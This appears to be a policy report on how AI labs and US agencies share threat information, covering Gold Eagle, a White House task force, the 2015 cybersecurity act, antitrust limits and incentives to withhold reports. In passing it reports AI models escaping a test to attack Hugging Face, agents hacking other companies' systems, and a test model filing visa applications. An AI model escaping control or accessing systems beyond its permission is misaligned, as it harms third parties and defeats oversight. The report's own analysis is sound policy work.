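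There is some evidence that sharing has already helped. Anthropic said that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which made it more confident about who was responsible. It also said it was giving technical indicators to other labs, cloud providers and authorities. But it did not say whether any of this sharing went through the Forum, or describe a campaign it stopped because of another lab's tip.

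Sharing has not stopped the attacks. Alibaba's campaign began 16 days after Bloomberg's report, and the one OpenAI described began in July. Sharing may have helped the labs catch these campaigns sooner or lose less to them, but the labs have published no evidence that it did.

The Forum's membership also limits its sharing. Its six members do not include the maker of Grok, which the agencies list among the models that Chinese developers distilled. A distiller that lost access to the members' models could still use those of other developers. The agencies recommend comparing activity across developers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to many models. Three members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, cover much of the cloud market, but the resellers are outside the Forum.

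On April 23, the White House's science and technology office promised to promote more information sharing among American developers and to help them detect unauthorized extraction, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026).

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Companies outside the Forum have formed their own group with a different purpose. In July 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open AI tools for defending computer systems. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) lists Cisco, Cloudflare, Hugging Face, IBM, Salesforce and Thinking Machines Lab among the founders. None of the founders it names belongs to the Forum, though its list is incomplete.

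On August 4 the alliance, by then more than 120 organizations, announced plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Organizations would confidentially report security incidents and near misses involving AI systems, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). Reviewers would examine everything that might have contributed, including the model, its safeguards, the tools it used and the people who supervised it. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and guidance for anyone to use.

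The Forum's members mainly want to protect their models from attackers and to warn each other about dangerous abilities. SAFE would study how AI systems fail in use, including cases with no attacker. Nvidia's announcement emphasized AI agents, which can take actions on their own. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that ordinary vulnerability reporting doesn't suit agents, because there may be no software flaw to fix when an agent finds and uses access it should not have. He expected reports of near misses to be the most valuable because companies rarely publish them.

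An incident from the weeks before the announcement shows the difference. An attacker broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Its staff tried to investigate with closed commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so the staff used an open model from Z.AI instead. (Two months later, federal agencies named Z.AI among the companies distilling American models.) According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI then revealed that the attacker was one of its own models, which had escaped from a test.

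Under the Forum's agreement, OpenAI could have told the other five members about the escape as a capability of concern, because that category covers models that act autonomously. Hugging Face could not have received the warning under the agreement. The draft principles for SAFE include timely notification of any affected organization and would apply equally to open and closed models.

SAFE's size would make it a poor place to exchange working jailbreaks, since any of more than 120 organizations could leak them. It would be better suited to sharing lessons from past incidents. SAFE was still a draft in August, and the alliance was asking the public to help develop it. Under the draft, no single vendor could control the findings, but reviewers would still need the developers' help. In the Hugging Face case, for example, only OpenAI had the full record of the test its model escaped from.

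## The federal vulnerability clearinghouse and incident reporting by AI developers

While the AI-ISAC remained a proposal, the federal government started two other channels in 2026. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that opened in July, receives reports of software flaws, including the many that AI models now find. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump announced in October, plans a system through which labs would warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

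### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have released models that can find large numbers of software flaws. US officials worried that attackers would use such models against banks, hospitals and energy networks, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Trump addressed the problem in Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026.

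The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The Secretary had to consult the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators could take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse was to coordinate scanning so that participants would not search the same code for the same flaws. It was also to find and confirm vulnerabilities, decide which most needed fixing, and help distribute patches.

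A separate part of the order deals with dangerous capabilities, which labs could otherwise report to each other through the Frontier Model Forum. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Agencies may share their test results with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says a company that takes part would likely work more closely with federal agencies on security but face more probing questions about its model's design, training data and safety tests.

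### From report to patch

The White House announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on July 14, twelve days after the order's deadline. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the White House said the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities from several industries. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it together, the law firm Wiley Rein told clients in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

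The government has said little about who takes part. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the participants included developers of open-source AI models, but did not name any. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that Anthropic was likely to join and had already promised federal officials advance access to threat intelligence.

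If a lab's model finds a flaw in a free software library that many water utilities depend on, the lab can report it through VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs the platform, which CISA already used for ordinary vulnerability reports. Gold Eagle adds software that can handle many more reports. It discards duplicates, checks whether each flaw is real and estimates how urgent it is.

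Reports then go to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at the same institute with decades of experience in vulnerability disclosure. Its analysts can contact the library's maintainers privately and coordinate a fix, but the maintainers still have to write the patch. Gold Eagle is then supposed to send the details quickly to software makers, federal agencies and infrastructure operators, and tell them which flaws to fix first. A utility that can't patch an old control system would need advice on other ways to reduce the risk.

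All this is coordinated disclosure on a larger scale. The lab in the example has found a weakness in someone else's product that attackers may not have exploited yet. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says a company under attack should use the existing channels for reporting incidents. Gold Eagle would therefore have been the wrong place for the 2024 tip about malicious emails to OpenAI's staff, and it isn't designed to help labs compare the accounts behind a distillation attack.

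### Objections to Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle cannot compel software makers to act on confirmed reports or organizations such as hospitals to install patches. CISA can issue binding directives on patching, but these generally apply only to federal civilian agencies.

The administration chose a voluntary design, and CISA has responded to the flood of reports mainly by ranking them. The agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat security conference in August. A ranking helps a willing company that has more patches than staff to install them, but it won't persuade an unwilling company to act. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and has co-written international standards on disclosure, doubts that a single ranking can serve everyone. She pointed out in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that at least two of the four criteria in CISA's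 directive on priorities depend on the organization. A hospital and a bank might reasonably install the same patches in a different order.

Even willing companies and volunteers have limited time to fix flaws. Moussouris cited Anthropic's public dashboard of the flaws it has reported, which showed patches for only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid bugs, or about 6 percent. That figure is uncertain because she also wrote that the dashboard had been stuck at 27 fixes since May, so the true number may have been higher. But her broader point, that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck, doesn't depend on the exact share.

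CERT/CC may also have too few analysts. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the center lacked the funding for enough of them and that reports could wait weeks or months. Attackers can now write a working exploit within minutes of learning about a flaw. The Software Engineering Institute says that automation and AI will analyze and rank reports before they reach CERT/CC. This should shorten the analysts' queue, but it could lengthen the maintainers' queue if more confirmed reports reach them.

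Funding for the clearinghouse is uncertain. The order relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it in its 2027 budget.

Another concern, raised by both Moussouris and the Congressional Research Service, is that someone could break into the clearinghouse. A database of unpatched flaws in important software would be extremely valuable to a state attacker, who would otherwise have to search many products or break into many companies to find them. CISA's own security record adds to the concern. Luta Security notes that keys to the agency's cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months.

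At the launch, the administration did not say how it would protect sensitive submissions, according to SC Media. Companies also can't be sure that the 2015 Act covers everything they might do through Gold Eagle. Wiley Rein advised them to consult lawyers and to look for protection in the terms of participation. A lab would have more reason to wait for an answer before submitting a flaw in its own product than before submitting one in someone else's.

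The complaint about duplication is partly about CISA. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had already given CISA the job of raising awareness of vulnerabilities. He wanted the government to rehire the agency's staff and rebuild its relationships with companies. Moussouris questioned putting the Treasury in charge, since it has no mission to coordinate vulnerabilities and lacks the trust of the researchers who find them. The Treasury does have ties to large banks, which were among the first companies to use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding flaws.

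The private sector had also started several projects shortly before the launch. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, the security firm Chainguard's Athena organizes findings, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell sells fixes. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said that most people would still report a flaw to the software's maker first and turn to the government when it needed national coordination. Lorenc runs one of the overlapping projects, but his account fits how disclosure already works.

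CISA has answered some of this criticism. In an August 14 fact sheet, it said it was helping to run the clearinghouse. Its guidance describes Gold Eagle as a way to strengthen the agency's handling of reports in VINCE, not as a replacement for existing disclosure programs. That makes the overlap with CISA's work look smaller than Stamos suggests, at least on the technical side, but it doesn't explain why the Treasury should be in charge.

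The clearinghouse has better support for two jobs. Federal agencies know which flaws foreign governments and criminal gangs are likely to exploit, so they could tell operators what to patch first. The agencies could also stop repeating each other's scans. Moussouris considers this the more realistic goal, because researchers outside the clearinghouse will keep scanning whatever they like.

The government doesn't appear to have published any figures on the use of Gold Eagle. The July announcement said reports were arriving but gave no number, and there is no public count of patches Gold Eagle has sped up. Moussouris urged it to record the rate and speed of repairs from the start so that it could later measure any improvement.

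### The incidents and the September accord

Gold Eagle deals with the flaws that AI finds in other people's software. The labs' own models became a concern over the summer and fall of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had acted outside their instructions and hacked into other companies' systems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) also mentions an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications.

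An incident like this can happen without an outside attacker. The affected organization may see an ordinary intrusion or a strange application form, while the lab has the record of what its model did. If the lab is slow to notice the incident or report it, nobody else is likely to work out what happened.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems worked as their designers intended (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). They promised to try to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical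 systems in unintended ways".

None of the commitments in these reports requires a company to share threat information with another lab or with the government. Auditors examining one company might discover an incident it had not disclosed, but other labs would learn of it only if someone passed the finding on.

The accord also covers different companies from the Frontier Model Forum. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the White House meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The first four are Forum members, but xAI and Nvidia are not. The Forum's other two members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign the accord. If the White House attached a sharing duty to the accord, it would therefore apply to xAI, the maker of Grok, but not to two of the largest cloud companies.

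Trump has called the accord "morally binding", and the White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the White House AI task force on October 4. According to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, it was to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense, is a vice chair, and Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor are the other leaders.

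The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) notes that this work reportedly includes recommendations on how companies report AI incidents and how the government responds to them. At the October meeting, the members agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, but did not discuss new laws or rules.

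Michael's job is to build the reporting system for labs. Stan reported that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force doesn't appear to have published a definition of any of these problems, a deadline for reporting them or a penalty for missing the deadline.

The definitions will matter a great deal for jailbreaks. People constantly try to get public models to break their rules, and many succeed in small ways. If labs had to report every success, Michael's office would receive far more reports than it could read. Requiring reports only of jailbreaks that unlock help with a serious attack would keep the volume manageable, but each lab would have to judge what counts as serious, and their judgments might differ. Thefts of model weights and break-ins at a lab are rarer and would be much easier to define.

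In October, the leaders also warned AI companies that they would not accept late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan. The warning about late reports gives a lab a reason to report quickly, but the other two may discourage reporting, since a prompt and honest report may show that the lab took too little corrective action. Clinton's 1998 design for a sharing center avoided this conflict by keeping regulation out of the center.

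The warning will probably work best for incidents that someone outside the lab would discover anyway. If a model breaks into another company's network, the victim may complain, so the lab gains little by waiting. But if only the lab's staff know about a near miss, the lab can avoid blame by saying nothing. Legal protection for prompt reports could reduce this problem, but the task force has not announced any.

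The system has no known legal force, but it may not be entirely voluntary in practice. The federal government buys AI systems and has other ways to pressure their developers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A lab aware of that suspension would take a warning from the country's intelligence chief seriously.

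The task force also deals with infrastructure operators, who could report attacks as victims. Reports of attacks that used AI would be hard to collect, because a bank that receives a fraudulent message usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The lab whose model wrote the message may be able to tell if it has the text. Reports from victims and labs would be more useful together, because a bank could supply the message and the labs could search their records for the account behind it. The task force could connect the two kinds of report, but it has not said that it will.

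### How the channels compare with the AI-ISAC

| | Gold Eagle | Super Intelligence Force reporting system | AI-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Open since July 2026 | In development | Proposal |
| Information covered | Software vulnerabilities, especially those that AI finds | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems at labs | AI security threats; unclear whether this means attacks on AI, attacks made with AI or both |
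| Direction of flow | From finders to the clearinghouse, then to software makers and operators | From labs to the government | Out to infrastructure sectors; contributors undecided |
| Members | AI developers, infrastructure operators and open-source groups, mostly unnamed | AI developers | Undecided |
| Lead agency | Treasury, with CISA and the Defense Department | Emil Michael of the Defense Department, for a task force under the Director of National Intelligence | Department of Homeland Security |
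| Voluntary? | Yes | No known legal duty, but the leaders have warned labs against delay | Yes, as proposed |

Gold Eagle resembles an ISAC more than Michael's system does, because its participants can expect to receive information in return. A utility that never reports a flaw still benefits from a good list of urgent patches. Michael's system, as officials have described it, sends information only from labs to the government. A lab that reports a break-in would help the government understand the threat, but another lab facing the same attackers would benefit only if officials decided to warn it.

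### Jobs that nobody does yet

No federal body is known to pass one lab's warning to all the others. The Forum does this for its six members, within the limits of its agreement, but xAI and smaller developers are outside it. The labs also have no regular way to warn the utilities and hospitals that their customers might attack. A lab can warn a victim directly, publish a report or tell the FBI, but it has to decide each time whom to contact. A well-designed AI-ISAC could pass warnings both among all the labs and from the labs to potential victims.

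Labs also lack an established way to get government intelligence about the groups trying to steal their model weights. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, might lead to one. It directs the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI, and the Congressional Research Service says this could include information sharing. If it does, the NSA may give labs the intelligence that supporters of the AI-ISAC hoped to get from Homeland Security.

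No federal body has the specific job of investigating serious AI incidents and publishing the lessons, as accident investigators do after a plane crash. Johnson (2026) reported in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that Senator Ed Markey proposed a board for this in September. The board would examine attacks that AI carries out and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI. The task force may investigate individual cases, but it also issues warnings and advises on policy, so companies might tell it less than they would tell a body that only looked for causes.

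CISA would be the natural agency to relay warnings to infrastructure operators, but it has been missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with operators on AI security without CISA. Cairncross and Clayton run the working group on the accord, but Cairncross's office doesn't have CISA's history of day-to-day work with utilities and hospitals.

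The agency might find it hard to do more even if the White House invited it to. It has lost about a third of its staff under Trump and has cut back its help to infrastructure operators, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, head of information security at the software company Palantir, to lead the agency, and a Senate committee scheduled his hearing for November 19.

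CISA's absence could delay the response to an emergency. If a lab discovers that a customer is using its model to break into a power company, the lab might tell Michael's office within the hour. Someone would then have to find the right person at the power company and explain what to look for. CISA has done that kind of work for years, but it has no visible role in the task force, which would first have to pass the warning to CISA.

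## Legal protection for companies that share

The lab's lawyers might also tell the security team not to send the warning to the power company. A company that shares a warning takes on legal risk, while most of the benefit goes to the recipient. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, before Congress passed the 2015 Act, general counsels were reluctant to share threat information because they feared lawsuits and attention from regulators.

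The lab takes several legal risks if it tells other labs and the government which customer used its model for the break-in, and how. If it accuses the wrong customer, that customer may sue. Privacy law may forbid the lab from sharing the customer's prompts. Rival labs that share information about a customer may face an antitrust claim. Once an agency has the report, a journalist or competitor can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and a regulator can read it as an admission that the lab's safeguards failed. If the report describes how the lab caught the customer, the lab may also lose any trade secret protection for that method.

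Congress dealt with each of these worries in the 2015 Act, though with limits.

| Worry | Protection for shared threat indicators | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must dismiss suits over sharing or receiving them | A victim can still sue over the breach itself |
| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange them and help each other stop an attack | No boycotts, price-fixing, or exchange of customer lists or competitive plans |
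| Public-records requests | Agencies must withhold them | Courts may require disclosure in a criminal case |
| Regulators | Agencies can't use them to regulate a company's lawful activities | Agencies may use them when writing cybersecurity rules |
| Privacy | Companies may share them despite other laws | The company must first remove personal details that it knows are unrelated to the threat |
| Trade secrets | Giving them to the government doesn't waive protection | The company must label them as proprietary if it wants agencies to treat them that way |

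### Where a company sends the information

A company's protection from lawsuits depends partly on how it shares threat indicators. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), a company that shares them with another company is covered whichever channel it uses. If it sends them electronically to the federal government, it generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system to be covered. The exceptions are follow-up messages about an earlier report and messages to the company's own regulator.

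This rule could complicate the reporting system that Emil Michael is building for the Super Intelligence Force. Under the U.S. Code, the president may designate a second agency to receive indicators, but not the Defense Department, where Michael is an undersecretary, or the NSA. A lab that emailed his office the addresses used in a break-in could lose its protection from lawsuits, though it would probably keep the exemption from public-records requests. In November the task force discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks without worrying about legal consequences, but EconoTimes described no new legal protection.

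The Act also doesn't require companies to share indicators or to act on those they receive. According to the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, officials can't use the Act to demand indicators or to make a federal contract conditional on sharing them.

### Four cases

The Act protects only threat indicators and "defensive measures", such as a detection rule that another company can run on its own network. In a fact sheet on its AI playbook, CISA (2025) confirmed that the Act protects AI-related information only if it fits one of these two definitions.

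Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a "cyber threat indicator" is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several things, including security vulnerabilities, attackers' reconnaissance and "a method of defeating a security control". Sharing information outside this definition isn't illegal for that reason, but the company has to rely on ordinary law, as it would have before 2015.

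An email address used to phish a lab's staff clearly fits the Act's definition, which includes ways to make a user with legitimate access "unwittingly enable the defeat of a security control". SweetSpecter attempted this when it sent a fake support request to OpenAI's employees. Before sharing the address, the lab would have to remove any employees' names that weren't directly connected to the threat. Even without the Act, the legal risk would be small, because competitors can't learn about the lab's prices or customers from an attacker's email address.

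A jailbreak prompt is harder to classify. It defeats a model's refusals, but those may not be a "security control", which Congress defined as a protection for the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of a computer system or its information. A jailbreak that makes an AI agent hand over another customer's files would clearly defeat such a control. But if a paying user gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the system keeps running and nobody's files leak. The lab could plausibly argue that the jailbreak damages the system's integrity by making it ignore its instructions, but this stretches a definition written with computer networks in mind.

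If the argument failed, labs could still share the jailbreak with each other at fairly low risk, provided they removed details about the user who wrote it. A lab that gave it to an agency would be less certain that it would stay confidential, because the agency would have to decide whether it qualified for the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information. If the 2015 Act applied, the agency would have to withhold it.

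One problem with sharing a list of accounts suspected of distillation is that distillation may not count as a "cybersecurity threat", since Congress excluded any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". Labs have a good reply when the accounts used false identities or tried to extract hidden reasoning, because those actions involve more than breaking a user agreement. They can also argue that the terms for business customers aren't consumer terms. Their case would be much weaker for a list of customers who had only asked too many questions.

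The second problem remains even if the labs win that argument. The Act does not permit competitors to exchange "customer lists" or organize boycotts, and a suspicious account still belongs to a customer. The safest course would be for labs to share patterns of suspicious activity, then each search its own records and decide whom to ban. Useful details could include the networks the accounts use, how they behave, and hashed prompts, which are prompts converted into codes that labs can compare without reading the text. The Act also does not stop companies from reporting suspected crimes to each other where other laws allow it, which could help with fraudulent accounts.

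These doubts have affected what labs do. The Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The article's claim that American companies aren't working together against distillation at all is too strong, because Bloomberg Law reports that three of them share information to detect it.

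An evaluation showing a dangerous capability is the least likely to qualify. If a lab finds that its unreleased model can help someone make a pathogen, nobody has attacked a computer system and no security control has failed. An evaluation of hacking ability might qualify in part, because any software flaws the model found would be security vulnerabilities, though the conclusion that the model is good at finding them would not be.

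The lab would then have to rely on contracts that keep the result confidential, the ordinary exemption for commercial information if it shared the result with an agency, and a general antitrust test known as the rule of reason. Under that test, a court weighs an arrangement's harm to competition against its competitive benefits. An exchange limited to the hazard and the test that revealed it would be easier to defend than one that included the model's release date, which might help rivals plan their products but would do little to help them test for the hazard.

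### What the antitrust agencies have said

Other industries had similar fears before the 2015 Act. In a joint policy statement in April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acknowledged that companies hesitated to share threat information because advisers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies said that antitrust should not be "a roadblock" to legitimate sharing. Threat information is usually technical, unlike the prices and business plans that competitors might use to coordinate.

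The statement explained how federal enforcers interpreted the law, but it couldn't prevent private lawsuits or state-law claims. Congress added the antitrust exemption 20 months later. Just Security argues that the exemption may have changed little about what was legal, but gave companies much more certainty.

AI developers had no equivalent statement as of August 2026. In late 2024, the two agencies had also withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000. The agencies were still working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. That might be acceptable for a permanent sharing agreement, but it is too slow for a warning about a campaign already under way.

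Labs have made legal protection for threat sharing politically harder to get by seeking permission for something much broader. They approached Congress and regulators about an exemption that would let them slow AI development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson, who helps lead the task force, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In September a private lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, of illegally coordinating a slowdown, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit gives a lab's lawyers a reason to examine any meeting with a competitor, even though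 it isn't about sharing jailbreaks or attackers' addresses.

Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that antitrust law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, although many wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. But the experts were asked about coordinating the release of new capabilities, which restricts competition far more than sharing a threat indicator does.

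### The July 2026 bill

Four members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill on July 23, 2026 to give AI developers some legal protection when they share information about AI threats. The sponsors say that current law permits sharing information about cyber threats but has no equivalent protection for AI threats (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026).

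The bill would cover three of the four cases better than the 2015 Act does. Labs could exchange evaluations showing that a model helps with biological or cyber weapons, and they could share jailbreaks that create certain serious risks. They could also work together against distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran if it significantly threatened national security. The country requirement could be hard to apply, because a lab may need other labs' data to discover which country is behind the accounts.

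The bill's antitrust protection would also be weaker than the 2015 Act's. Under the Act, qualifying exchanges do not violate antitrust law. The bill offers only an affirmative defense, so a company that was sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. A cautious lawyer might still advise against sharing if the company could win only after an expensive case. The defense covers only antitrust claims, so it wouldn't stop a customer from suing over privacy.

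The bill goes beyond information sharing and allows companies to coordinate delays in developing or releasing models if they first notify the Justice Department. The Just Security article supports this provision, and its writers helped develop the proposal through the Law Reform Institute. The provision may also make the bill harder to pass, since officials already distrust the labs' requests for permission to slow down. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to attach an antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill.

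### The Act's lapses and extensions

The 2015 Act was temporary from the start. Congress let it expire on September 30, 2025, and has since extended it for months at a time.

| When Congress acted | Expiry date it set |
|---|---|
| December 18, 2015 | September 30, 2025 |
| November 12, 2025, after a lapse of about six weeks | January 30, 2026 |
| Early 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

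Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports a second lapse in the law. The lapse would have fallen between the January 30 expiry and the next extension, and probably lasted only days. Congress passed the latest extension as part of a stopgap funding bill, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

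The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) told clients that information shared while the Act was in force stays protected even if the Act later expires. A lab therefore only needs to worry about reports it makes after an expiry, especially if it wants to build an automated system or sign a long agreement that relies on the Act.

On November 2, 2026, business groups began another campaign for a ten-year renewal. The coalition of 35 industry groups included banks and utilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). They want Congress to extend the Act through 2035 in the annual defense bill, which lawmakers consider must-pass. In their letter, the groups called the need "urgent" because of AI threats (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

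A standoff in Congress has held up long-term renewal of the Act for more than a year, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). In 2025 Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, resisted a simple renewal and wanted to add free-speech restrictions on CISA. As of December 5, the Act was due to expire in six days.

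A ten-year renewal would give labs lasting protection when they share phishing addresses and other ordinary indicators. Unless Congress also changed the definitions, the law would still not cover most capability evaluations, and it would remain unclear whether it covers information about jailbreaks and distillation.

### What happened to sharing during the lapse

The 2025 lapse was a rare chance to see how much companies depend on the Act. Two weeks in, industry sources told Axios that companies were sharing threat intelligence with the federal government more slowly because business leaders were consulting their lawyers more often (*Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved*, 2025). Supporters of the Act would expect this effect, but the sources were unnamed and came from industries that wanted a renewal, and Axios did not report how large the slowdown was.

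The cause is harder to identify because the protections expired just as the federal government shut down, when agencies may have had fewer people to receive and answer reports. A comparison of sharing between companies, which didn't require federal staff, would be more informative, but nobody appears to have published one.

CNAS argues that the Act has "demonstrably strengthened" American cyber defenses by giving companies the confidence to share and helping ISACs grow. But the first ISACs opened 16 years before Congress passed the Act, so companies were willing to share at least some information without it. The lapse suggests that the protections make lawyers quicker to approve a report, but it provides little evidence of how many reports companies would withhold if the protections ended permanently.

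### The end of CIPAC

Companies also need a way to talk privately with officials before they have a specific indicator to report. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) provided one from 2006 until the Department of Homeland Security ended it in March 2025.

CIPAC mattered because it was exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that generally requires public notice, open meetings and public records when an agency sets up a group of outsiders to give it collective advice. Congress later let the Homeland Security Secretary exempt advisory committees from these rules, and the department used that power for CIPAC. Power companies and officials could then discuss weaknesses in the electric grid without opening the meetings to the public, including potential attackers.

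Without CIPAC, an official could still call one lab about an attack, because a conversation with a single company isn't an advisory committee. A regular meeting at which six labs jointly advised the government on protecting model weights might count as one. Lawyers would have to decide whether the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied, or the participants would have to avoid giving advice as a group.

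The replacement for CIPAC is ANCHOR-CI, a framework of topical working groups that CISA's Nick Andersen described in February 2026. The Secretary can exempt it from the 1972 law under the same power that covered CIPAC, but the exemption would only let the meetings stay private. A lab that gave officials a list of suspicious accounts at a meeting would still need the 2015 Act, or some other law, to protect the list.

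## Would developers join and contribute?

Even with full legal protection, a lab could join a sharing body and send it nothing. Joining usually requires little, and members get everyone else's warnings. Contributing takes staff time, may expose the lab's own weaknesses, and mostly helps other companies. A large membership is therefore poor evidence that labs are sharing information.

### The temptation to hold back

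Economists took up this problem soon after the first ISACs opened. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modeled two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. Each wants to minimize its spending plus its expected loss from a breach. When firm 2 shares what it knows, firm 1 benefits as if it had spent some of firm 2's money itself. In the simplest version, firm 1's expected cost is:

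cost₁ = P(x₁ + θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two firms' security spending, and θ₂ is the fraction of its security information that firm 2 shares. L₁ is firm 1's loss from a breach. P is the probability of a breach, which falls as the total in parentheses rises, though each extra dollar reduces it less than the one before.

Firm 1 stops spending when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. If it would spend N₁ on its own, then with firm 2 sharing it spends:

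x₁ = N₁ − θ₂x₂

Each firm cuts its security budget by the value of the information it receives, so both spend less and end up exactly as secure as before.

Suppose two labs would each spend $90 million a year on security if they worked alone (the numbers here are invented). If each shares half of its security information, each needs to spend only $60 million, because the information it receives is worth $30 million to it. Now suppose Lab 1 stops contributing but keeps reading Lab 2's reports. Lab 2 receives nothing and goes back to spending $90 million. The half it shares is worth $45 million to Lab 1, which now needs to spend only $45 million itself instead of $60 million.

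| Illustration: yearly security spending | Lab 2 shares half | Lab 2 shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 shares half | Lab 1: $60 million; Lab 2: $60 million | Lab 1: $90 million; Lab 2: $45 million |
| Lab 1 shares nothing | Lab 1: $45 million; Lab 2: $90 million | Lab 1: $90 million; Lab 2: $90 million |

The risk of a breach is the same in all four cases, so the labs care only about spending. If Lab 2 shares, Lab 1 saves $15 million by not sharing. If Lab 2 doesn't share, Lab 1 spends $90 million whether or not it shares. Lab 2 faces the same choice. So neither lab shares, and each spends $90 million, although each would spend only $60 million if both shared.

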